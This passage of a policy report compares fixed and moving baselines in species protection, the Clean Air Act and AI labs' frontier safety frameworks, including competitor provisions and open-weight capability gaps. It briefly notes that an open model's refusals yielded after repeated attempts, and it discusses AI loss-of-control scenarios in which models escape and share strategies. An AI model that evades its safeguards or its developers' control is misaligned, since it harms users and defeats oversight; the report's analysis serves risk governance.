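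4. It planned to consider the wider condition of the species only if this comparison showed an appreciable net effect.

The court rejected the first two steps because Congress had set broad goals, such as flood control, without telling the agencies exactly how to run the dams. The dams' existence was part of the baseline, but the effects of operating them counted as effects of the project because the agencies could choose how to operate them.

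The judges also faulted the Service for comparing the project with a badly degraded river without asking whether their combined effect would endanger the fish. Under this approach, a series of modest harms could gradually destroy a species. The judges called this a "slow slide into oblivion" and considered it one of the things the Act was meant to prevent. They also objected that the Service had considered only whether the fish would survive, and not whether they could recover.

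The court kept the counterfactual test and added a limit on the species' resulting condition. A project jeopardizes a species only if it makes the species' condition worse, so an agency can still approve a project that leaves the species better off. But an agency may not push a species from precarious survival into likely extinction, or do further harm to one already in jeopardy. The court did not replace the moving baseline with a fixed one, such as the river before the dams, or hold agencies responsible for all past damage.

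The regulations define jeopardy as an appreciable reduction in a species' likelihood of survival and recovery, without a numerical threshold, so officials have to judge what counts as appreciable.

### The same dispute in 2026

In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon found in another ruling, *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2026), that the Service had probably repeated its mistake. The Service's 2020 opinion no longer used a reference operation, but according to the court, the Service had focused on the agencies' proposed changes and treated existing dam operations as part of the baseline without saying so.

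The ruling illustrates the difference with a dam that normally kills 1,000 fish. If the agencies change its operation so that it kills only 900, the Service would conclude that the plan saves 100 fish, while the plan's opponents would conclude that it kills 900. If there are only 1,100 fish, the plan may jeopardize the species even though it kills fewer fish than before.

The two sides disagree about what would happen without the plan. The Service's comparison makes sense if the dams would otherwise keep operating as before, and the opponents' does if continuing to operate them is itself a decision for which the agencies are responsible. The courts have favored the opponents because the Act covers everything agencies choose to do, including what they choose to keep doing.

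The February ruling was preliminary. It granted part of what the opponents had asked for, and the federal government appealed on March 27, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service*.

In 2019 the government changed the definition of damage to critical habitat so that a project counted as harmful only if it appreciably reduced the value of the habitat "as a whole". Under this rule, a project that destroyed 1% of a large habitat could pass, and so could the next 1% project. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck out those words and restored the earlier definition in *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior*. The Fish and Wildlife Service has appealed, according to the National Law Review.

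The March ruling left the definition of the environmental baseline unchanged, but the government wants to change it. *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2025) proposes defining the baseline as the "current condition" of the species or habitat, evaluated at the time of the proposed action. This would make it explicit that the baseline moves as conditions change. The agencies told the court that they expected to submit final rules by October 31, 2026. Congress could also settle the definition, as a House committee has recommended a bill that would define the baseline in the Act itself (Ibrahim, 2026, *Endangered Species Act Evolving*).

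### How often agencies refuse

Refusals are very rare. Malcom and Li examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015 (*Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act*, 2015). The Service did not stop or extensively alter a single project because it found jeopardy or damage to critical habitat.

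This could mean that consultation works, because agencies redesign harmful projects before the Service has to object, or that individual projects are nearly always too small to draw an objection. Telling which would require a running total of the harm to each species, but GAO reported in 2009 that the Service had no systematic way to track how much harm it had authorized for most protected species.

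Another American law, the Marine Mammal Protection Act, does give wildlife officials a numerical limit. Scientists calculate how many whales, dolphins or seals people can kill each year while still allowing a population to reach or stay at a healthy level. They multiply a cautious estimate of the population by half its maximum growth rate and by a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, which is lower for endangered populations. For 1,000 endangered whales with a maximum growth rate of 4% and a recovery factor of 0.1, the limit is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1, or two deaths a year.

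Deaths from fishing nets and ship strikes both count toward this limit, which falls if the population shrinks. When deaths exceed the limit, the law generally requires officials to draw up a plan to reduce them, but officials do not automatically stop fishing.

### Clean air: a limit on the total increase

The US Clean Air Act has a program that limits total new pollution in clean areas. National standards already set a ceiling on how much of each pollutant the air may contain, but a ceiling alone would let companies pollute the cleanest parts of the country until they were almost as dirty as the law allows. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued in court that the Act was also meant to protect clean air, and won in 1972. Congress wrote detailed rules into the Act in 1977, under the name "prevention of significant deterioration".

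Before a company builds a large plant in an area that meets the standards, it must install the best available pollution controls and use computer models to predict how much the plant will add to pollution in the surrounding air. The company then has to meet two limits:

- **The increment.** This is the most that pollution may rise above a fixed baseline. It is a cumulative cap, so it also stops a series of small additions that would each pass against a fixed baseline alone.
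- **The ceiling.** Total pollution may not exceed the national standard, even if part of the increment is left.

The baseline is a pollutant's concentration in the area when a company submits the first complete application for a large plant after a date set by regulation. For fine particles, that date is October 20, 2011. Later permits do not change the baseline.

The size of the increment depends on how much protection an area receives. The figures below are for fine particles averaged over 24 hours, in micrograms per cubic meter of air.

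| Type of area | Increment | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, such as large national parks and wilderness areas | 2 | 35 |
| Class II, most other clean areas | 9 | 35 |
| Class III, areas that states choose for more development | 18 | 35 |

Suppose a Class II area has a baseline of 18 micrograms and four companies apply, one after another, to build plants. For simplicity, assume all the plants affect the same place on the same days.

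| Plant | Adds | Total increase since the baseline | Resulting concentration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 22 | Permit |
| B | 3 | 7 | 25 | Permit |
| C | 2 | 9 | 27 | Permit |
| D | 2 | 11 | 29 | Refuse |

Plant D would add half as much pollution as Plant A and leave the air well below the ceiling of 35, but the state refuses it because the first three plants have used up the increment. If the state had compared each plant with the air on the day of its application and allowed an increase of up to 4 micrograms, all four would have passed.

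In a dirtier area, pollution can reach the ceiling before it uses up the increment. With a baseline of 30, Plant A would raise the concentration to 34 and pass. Plant B would raise it to 37 and fail, even though 5 micrograms of the increment would be left.

The system favors whoever applies first. Plant D might create more jobs than Plant A or make something more useful, but Plant A has already taken its share.

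### How reductions make room

Plant D can still go ahead if someone reduces pollution. If an old factory that was already operating at the baseline date installs filters that lower the concentration by 3 micrograms, the total increase since the baseline falls from 9 to 6. Plant D would raise it to 8, so the state can now permit it. The owner of Plant D might pay for the filters. Closing Plant A would also make room, because its 4 micrograms would no longer count.

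This works because fine particles usually leave the air within days or weeks, so pollution soon falls when a plant closes or installs filters. A salmon population, by contrast, may take decades to recover after a dam stops killing fish, or may never recover.

However, the public may not keep the benefit of a reduction, because the increment limits how dirty the air may become but does not require it to get cleaner. Once the old factory has installed its filters, Plant D can use 2 of the 3 micrograms they free.

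### Problems with keeping count

A monitoring station measures all the pollution in the air, including whatever was there before the baseline date. To find out how much of the increment is left, officials have to model today's emissions and those of the baseline period. For sulfur dioxide, this can mean estimating what power plants emitted in the 1970s.

Such estimates can determine whether pollution in an area exceeds legal limits. In the early 2000s, the Environmental Protection Agency modeled sulfur dioxide in Theodore Roosevelt National Park in North Dakota and other protected areas nearby, and found that pollution had exceeded the increments. North Dakota's own modeling found no violations. They disagreed about several assumptions, including how to estimate emissions in the baseline period. A higher estimate for that period makes the increase since then look smaller, so officials can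 change the result by revising the baseline figures, even if the baseline period stays the same.

Officials can also lose track of small sources. Once the baseline is set, new traffic and small factories also use up the increment, but they do not need a permit under this program. States are supposed to review their plans periodically and correct any violations, but they often do not do the detailed calculation until a company applies to build another large plant, and by then the increment may already be used up.

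There is a further gap because the baseline is not set until a company first applies to build a large plant. If no company applies until 2030, the baseline will include most of the pollution that small sources have added by then, and that pollution will not count against the increment.

The EPA has also allowed a marginal test back into the system. Under guidance it issued in 2018, states may treat a plant's contribution as insignificant if it is below 1.2 micrograms for fine particles over 24 hours in a Class II area. Suppose Plant D would add only 1 microgram. The state could permit it even though the increment is used up, on the grounds that such a small amount does not contribute to the violation. The same reasoning would apply to each later plant that adds 1 microgram.

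In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier regulation of this kind because the regulation gave officials no discretion to look further when a small addition might break the limit. The 2018 guidance gives them that discretion. The Sierra Club challenged the guidance, but in 2020 the same court dismissed the case without deciding whether the approach was lawful, because states do not have to follow the guidance and must justify each permit themselves.

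## AI releases: when existing models are the comparison

American law limits how much pollution may increase in a clean area, and state officials decide which new plants fit within the limit. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much danger a new model may add and what to compare it with. They put these rules in published policies called safety frameworks, which list the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need.

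A framework typically has two thresholds, according to a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The first is a capability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. The second applies once a model has that capability, when the company must decide whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release.

A company might conclude that its own model is not dangerous because people can already get the same help from a competitor's model. Or it might accept that its model is dangerous but use weaker safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weak ones. Some companies make a similar comparison when they decide how well to protect a model's weights from theft.

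By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published frameworks. In a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Those six companies were also the only members the Frontier Model Forum listed in its report.

| Company | Provision in October 2025 | What the comparison could change | Newest version by September 2026 |
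|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Safeguards | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones | Safeguards | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May relax security for a model that is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | Protection of weights | April 2026 |
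| Meta | Treats a model as "critical" only if the threat would not occur without it | Whether the model is dangerous | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Measures the help a model gives beyond available tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model is dangerous | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Measures the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools | Whether the model is dangerous | February 2025 |

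Most of these provisions were less than a year old. The Forum's report explains that they are appealing because a company that holds itself to a fixed historical standard could fall behind if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The report also warns that comparing each model with the current market may lead to "risk creep", and leaves the choice of baseline open.

### Deciding whether a model is dangerous

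If a company compares its new model with an open-weight model that helps attackers almost as much, the new model may need no special safeguards, even if it helps them far more than textbooks and web search do. Microsoft's 2025 framework allowed this comparison, because its baseline included "currently available open-weights models". Amazon looked for a material increase over "other publicly available research or existing tools", a phrase that may or may not cover other companies' AI models.

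Meta's condition was harder to meet. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose three companies have each published a model good enough for a certain attack. If any one of the models had never existed, attackers would have used another, so none of the three is critical, even though the attack would be impossible if none of them existed. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied this condition in practice.

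Meta also weighed benefits when it decided how to release models below the critical threshold. This is reasonable for a single release, since a very useful model may justify some risk. But another company could then include that model in its baseline and release an equally risky one that is much less useful.

A company that uses a comparison in this way has no exception to announce. It has not lowered any safeguards, because its own rules never required them for this model.

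### Lowering safeguards after a competitor's release

Anthropic's and OpenAI's provisions apply to models dangerous enough to need safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The baseline could therefore include a model that did not exist yet, much as American officials once raised computer export thresholds because faster machines were on the way.

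In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "high" or "critical" capability and no comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI promises to acknowledge any such change publicly.

Anthropic argues that if attackers can already get the same help from a competitor's model, lowering its own safeguards would add only a small risk. Similarly, OpenAI argues that the competitor's release limits what its own safeguards can achieve. Williams and colleagues think companies may also worry about the time and money safeguards take, and they doubt that one company can reliably judge another's safeguards from outside.

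OpenAI was still using this framework in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to meet new legal requirements but called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The competitor provision also covers critical capabilities, so if another developer released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could consider weakening its own.

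Anthropic went further and rewrote its policy, announcing version 3.0 in February (Anthropic, 2026). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares it with the previous version one commitment at a time. In the old policy, Anthropic promised not to train models capable enough to need its stricter security standard until that standard was in place, and to pause training if necessary.

Version 3.0 replaced this promise with one for periods when Anthropic is ahead. It applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed to achieve this. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

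Before version 3.0, Anthropic had to apply its safeguards unless it had evidence that a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, its promise to delay applies only if it has evidence about its competitors. If Anthropic cannot tell how close a competitor is, the promise does not apply.

Anthropic said it wanted commitments that one company could realistically keep, and it moved other measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

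### Protecting a model's weights

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, did not compare DeepMind's models with competitors' models. A sentence in the February 2025 version made adopting DeepMind's safety protocols depend partly on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. DeepMind removed that sentence in September 2025, but the new version allowed it to relax security for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of "other publicly available models that have weaker security".

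Relaxing security against model theft is easier to justify than weakening safeguards against misuse, because a thief gains little by stealing DeepMind's model if anyone can download an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open models when setting security. They found the code less clear about whether companies may use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

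The argument is less convincing if the competitor's model is closed but badly protected, because thieves could steal the capability but do not have it yet. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing the competitor's weights and a 1% chance of stealing DeepMind's. If the two thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a given year is 10.9%. If DeepMind lowers its security to the competitor's level, that chance rises to 19%.

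Zhu and GovAI describe the September 2025 version differently. Zhu finds that it was the first to let marginal risk relative to competitors inform release decisions, while GovAI says DeepMind introduced the concept in February and then removed part of it. Both can be right, because the February sentence was about whether DeepMind would adopt its protocols, while the new provision was about decisions on individual models.

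### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen found an inconsistency that can mislead readers when a company changes baselines between reports.

Suppose a company's 2024 model raises a novice's test score by 20 points over web search. Its 2026 model raises the score by 45 points over web search, but by only 3 points over the best open-weight model. If the company reports 20 points in 2024 and 3 points in 2026, its models appear to have become safer, although a novice can now do much more with them.

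| Model | Increase over web search (pre-AI baseline) | Increase over the best open model (post-AI baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | **20 points** | Not reported |
| 2026 model | 45 points | **3 points** |

(The figures in bold are the ones the company publishes.)

A single framework can also mix fixed and moving baselines. DeepMind's February 2025 framework set a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. That baseline was fixed, but whether DeepMind would adopt its safety protocols depended partly on what other organizations were doing at the time, which could change from month to month.

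In September 2025 DeepMind replaced "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates" and dropped the example of a doubling. "Historical rates" might still refer to the years before AI contributed much to research, in which case the threshold has only become less precise. But the new wording would also allow DeepMind to use a more recent period, against which the same acceleration would look smaller. If AI progress reaches twice its 2020–2024 rate by 2026 and three times that 2020–2024 rate by 2027, it will be only 50% faster in 2027 than in 2026.

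Most companies do not state how much total risk they would accept either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from the management of other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. A company can therefore conclude that each release adds little risk without having set a limit on the total.

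### How the frameworks themselves have changed

The frameworks are also a baseline, because outsiders judge a company against its promises. If the company weakens a promise, auditors who read only the latest version will judge it against the weaker one. Zhu therefore compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers and checked whether each developer identified the changes in its account of the revision.

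Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. In 64% of the cases where a significant change, including a new commitment, came with an explanation, the explanation did not clearly identify what had changed. Companies were also more likely to leave out changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one.

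The figures are less certain than they look, because language models did much of the coding and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if one part became stronger and another weaker. Without those mixed cases, the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 70%. The count covers commitments of every kind, so it does not show that competition caused the weakening. Some early promises may have proved impractical.

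In March 2025, Meta replaced the published file without giving it a new version number, and deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covered. The framework then no longer covered a model that only matched the existing frontier.

This makes the framework's scope depend on what competitors release. Suppose the best existing model is at level 80 and Meta is developing one at level 85, which the framework covers. If a competitor releases a level-90 model first, the framework no longer covers Meta's model, although that model is as dangerous as before.

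Meta's old framework ruled out releasing a "high" risk model. Its new framework, published in April 2026, permits release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This change does not depend on what competitors do, and Meta listed it openly. Meta also added many commitments, so the revision was not simply a weakening.

### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is still the best-documented release decision of this kind. The decision drew on tests of a maliciously fine-tuned version of the model. OpenAI trained this version on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model to solve hacking challenges in a programming environment.

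OpenAI then made two arguments that rely on different baselines. One compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "high" capability level in both biology and cybersecurity under OpenAI's own framework. The fine-tuned model performed worse overall than o3, so if o3 did not need the safeguards for that level, the fine-tuned model did not need them either. This argument did not depend on other companies' open models.

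The other argument was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. The baseline was the open-weight models available in the summer of 2025, and it would have been different a year earlier.

OpenAI therefore did not need its competitor provision, which covers safeguards for models that reach the high or critical level. The first argument might have been enough for release even if no other open model had existed. So gpt-oss is a clear example of a counterfactual test, but weak evidence that a moving baseline led a company to release a model it would have withheld under a fixed one. The evidence would be stronger if a company found that its open model had reached the high level but released it because other models were equally capable.

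Other companies compare their releases with open-weight models, as Meta did for its Code World Model and Thinking Machines Lab did for Inkling. DeepSeek's release policy uses the same kind of baseline. Not all of these companies treat the comparison as sufficient grounds for release.

OpenAI's framework contains another rule that resembles the use of predicates for medical devices. According to Zhu, a footnote in the 2025 version provides that a model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if OpenAI made it by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing a model below the high level. (Distilling means training a model on another model's outputs.)

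Suppose the high level begins at 70, and OpenAI fine-tunes a level-60 model to reach 66, then fine-tunes the result to reach 72. If each model inherits its parent's status, the third model can cross the threshold without new safeguards. Because of the word "ordinarily", OpenAI can still choose to test the third model. Its work on gpt-oss, in which it fine-tuned a model and measured the result, is a good precedent.

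### How fast the open-weight baseline rises

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 4 to 7 months for two models from 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with little security experience to problems for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. In the second, models attacked simulated networks. One of these attacks, on a simulated company network, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

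| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Reached as far as Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | Below Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model in cybersecurity | More than 7 months |

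The last result falls outside the 4 to 7 months in AISI's summary. AISI takes its range from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, which makes sense for measuring the open frontier. AISI also treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how the models would perform against a well-protected company.

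A shrinking gap means the open-weight baseline is rising faster than the closed frontier. Roughly, using the middle of each range, open models trailed by about 8 months in May 2025 and so matched the closed models of September 2024. A year later, they trailed by about five and a half months and matched the closed models of around the start of December 2025. In 12 months, they had covered about 14.5 months of closed-model progress. The two ranges overlap slightly and come from a small number of models, so the gap may have shrunk by less than this.

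AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar estimate of four to eight months, based on outside data, and finds that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years.

The gap also affects how soon a company could use a competitor provision. Suppose a company releases a closed model in January with strict safeguards, and no open model is as capable. If open models trail by 4 to 7 months, one will match it between May and August. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, a few more attempts were enough to get it to comply. If the closed model is at OpenAI's high level, the main condition for lowering its safeguards could therefore be met within about half a year. OpenAI would still have to find that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

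This pattern may not hold after a sudden advance. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. If open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, they would reach that level between August and November, but AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open developers would repeat the jump.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing center, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest closed models with strong cyber capabilities in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 raised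 the open-weight baseline by 8 points but remained 44 points below the American models.

The Decoder also suggests that distillation may explain why K3 trails. If Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, each closed release helps raise the open-weight baseline some months later. American companies would then be comparing their new models partly with models derived from their old ones. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from distillation.

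Capability scores also leave out price, another way the baseline can change. AISI estimates that, on short tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. With $1,000, an attacker could run about 80 such tasks on Opus 4.5 or about 3,570 on the DeepSeek model. Comparing only their success rates on these tasks would show no difference. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and actual costs may vary. Even so, a new open model could add considerable risk by making attacks cheaper, even if it is no more capable than the last one.

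### The American review of closed models

In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required a framework for testing advanced AI models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as focusing mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Officials previewed the framework for AI companies on August 4.

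The White House framework for testing AI models covers only closed models, according to people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it applies to those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it expressly does not restrict open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published the text, so these accounts depend on unnamed sources.

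Participation is voluntary. During a review of up to 30 days before release, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

Because of the exemption, this review does not examine the models that matter most to an open-weight baseline. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the review omits the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. If one of these companies publishes a dangerous model, American developers can include it in their baselines the next day, even if they submit their own closed models for review.

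Including open models in the framework would not necessarily solve this, because a Chinese company could decline a voluntary American review. Governments can also test open models without it. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 after Moonshot launched it but before the planned release of its weights. Their results showed how far the baseline was about to rise, but Moonshot did not need their permission to publish the weights.

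The framework's scope may also move. Axios reports that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If officials take the term to mean the best models available at the time, a closed model at level 80 would qualify for review when the frontier is at 80, but perhaps not a year later when the frontier is at 100. It could then escape review despite being as capable as models officials once thought worth examining. The indexing clause in American export law similarly allowed officials to stop controlling older products as technology advanced.

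*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the organization Concordia AI, similarly applies only to open models that approach or match the current frontier in risky areas, to avoid burdening developers of the many weaker ones. But it also advises developers to start safety measures at lower levels of capability for open models than for closed ones, because they cannot monitor or withdraw an open model after publishing it.

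The American exemption may not last. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. Fortune reported that some people in the industry thought the exemption could hurt open developers, because customers might prefer closed models the government had reviewed.

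## Is the erosion a reason to reject counterfactual tests?

Even the AI companies' own industry body warns that comparing each new model with existing ones can let danger grow unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for what happens when several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot. Critics of counterfactual tests build an argument on this worry:

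1. Each permitted model becomes part of the baseline for the next decision.
2. Each one adds a small but real amount of risk.
3. These increases accumulate.
4. The purpose of the test is to keep total risk acceptable.

If all four premises are true, a company or regulator can apply the test correctly every time and still permit a series of releases that defeats the test's purpose. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the same warning about accumulation as the 2026 report, and advises companies and regulators to set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that moving baselines can create a false sense of safety, because industry-wide risk may rise undetected.

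The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is true only in some cases.

### Whether permitted models enter the baseline

An open-weight model enters the baseline because it stays available. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but the 2026 report notes that determined people can still find copies that others have stored or reposted. By contrast, a developer can withdraw a closed model.

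In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that comparing a new language model with existing ones can be useful. But they think no developer should justify an open release by comparing its marginal risk with that of the previous open release. They call this practice "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They also object to comparing a frontier model with every other available model, because some widely copied models lack adequate safeguards and can already cause significant harm.

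The difference between open and closed models also matters when a company cites a closed model to justify an open release. Suppose a closed model at level 80 is on sale in January, and a company publishes the weights of another level-80 model, arguing that this adds no risk. In March, the closed model's developer shuts it down after discovering that criminals are using it. The criminals would have lost their level-80 help, but they can now switch to the open model. The open release therefore adds a great deal of risk from March onward, even though it added none in January.

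Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Whether growth is exponential depends on how the rule defines a small increase. A tolerance set in points allows the same increase with each release. But if each release may add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6 and twenty by about 6.7. Growth can speed up even under a tolerance set in points, because developers release more models each year, as Raman and colleagues point out. They do not estimate how fast risk has grown in practice.

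Some of what enters a moving baseline comes from sources other than earlier AI releases. The Frontier Model Forum objects to fixed baselines partly because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a scientific journal publishes a method in 2026 that makes a dangerous virus easier to grow. A regulator who insisted on a 2023 baseline would blame a model that explains this method for the added danger, even though anyone can read the method in the journal.

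The critics therefore have a good objection to counting permitted models in the baseline, but not to updating it for other reasons. The foreign availability test in American export law made a similar distinction by counting foreign suppliers but not American ones.

### When a model is truly redundant

Defenders of counterfactual tests can reply that refusing a model prevents no harm if the model adds no risk beyond what already exists. Many such models also cannot accumulate into a danger, because each one adds zero risk.

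So the critics' argument depends on real increases that the test lets through, including any that developers produce by splitting a large step into smaller ones.

Whether a small increase passes also depends on how the evaluator treats uncertainty. Suppose a company tolerates an increase of 3 points on a biology test. A trial finds that the new model raises scores by 1 point on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 5. The model passes if the company judges it by the average and fails if the company judges it by the upper end of the interval. A company that uses only averages could approve five such models in a row, although the data for each would be consistent with an increase of 5 points. Raman and colleagues advise running a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold.

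Even two equally capable models may not be redundant. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's. There may be other conditions.

| Condition | Why it may fail | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the competitor's model | Its dangerous capabilities may not be public, so attackers may be using a better-known model | Questionable |
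| Attackers can switch to it easily | It may need more computing power or technical skill, especially if it is open and they are used to a closed one | Questionable, though switching is probably easy in most cases |
| Attackers gain nothing by using both models together | The two models may have different strengths | Unlikely |

Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and a competitor's open model would provide it. Only 70 of them have heard of that model, and only 50 of those 70 have the skill and equipment to run it. If a company then weakens the safeguards on a popular chatbot that all 100 already use, the number who can get help doubles from 50 to 100, even though the chatbot is no more capable than the open model.

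On the last condition, Raman and colleagues cite a study in which open models working together outperformed single models. An attacker might, for example, use one model to plan an attack and another to write the code. A company that tests its model only against each rival separately would miss this.

The conditions are easier to meet when a company releases another open model. People who download open models can often find several on the same website and run them with the same software, so they can switch easily. The existence of an open model is therefore a better argument for releasing another of the same capability than for weakening the safeguards on a closed chatbot with millions of users.

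A company that wants to weaken its safeguards also has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own and less well protected. Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while still determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a rival's model is harder, because its developer may exaggerate its capabilities and keep some of its safeguards secret.

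Overestimating a rival's capability or underestimating its safeguards makes weaker safeguards look acceptable. Williams and colleagues think competitive pressure could reinforce such mistakes, because a company under pressure to move quickly has less reason to look for them.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument from redundancy assumes that someone who cannot get help from one model will get it from another. This makes sense for a terrorist looking for instructions, but someone who receives bad medical advice from a chatbot was not looking for harmful advice and would not have gone to a competitor's chatbot to get it.

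Suppose Company A has 10 million users and its chatbot seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them. Company B has 90 million users, and its safeguards have reduced the rate of serious harm to 1 in a million.

| | People harmed by A's chatbot | People harmed by B's chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps its safeguards | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| B lowers its safeguards to A's level | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

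Company A's weak safeguards do not reduce the harm that Company B would cause by copying them. Williams and colleagues give similar examples of accident risk, including chatbots that damage people's mental health or assist suicide attempts. These harms grow with the number of people exposed, so a competitor's recklessness is a poor reason to expose more people.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. If one model has a 1% chance of causing this, a second, equally risky model would nearly double the chance, to 1.99% if the two are independent. Williams and colleagues warn that the total risk could be higher if several models escaped, because they might amplify each other's harmful behavior or exchange code and strategies.

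When the chances are this small, marginal risk is still a fairly good guide. With three such models, the total chance is 2.97%, and the third model adds 0.98 points, about a third of the total. Marginal risk becomes a less reliable guide when each developer's risk is large.

Suppose three developers are each trying to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, and all three are equally likely to succeed first. The first system built determines what happens to the world, and it has a 10% chance of being safe.

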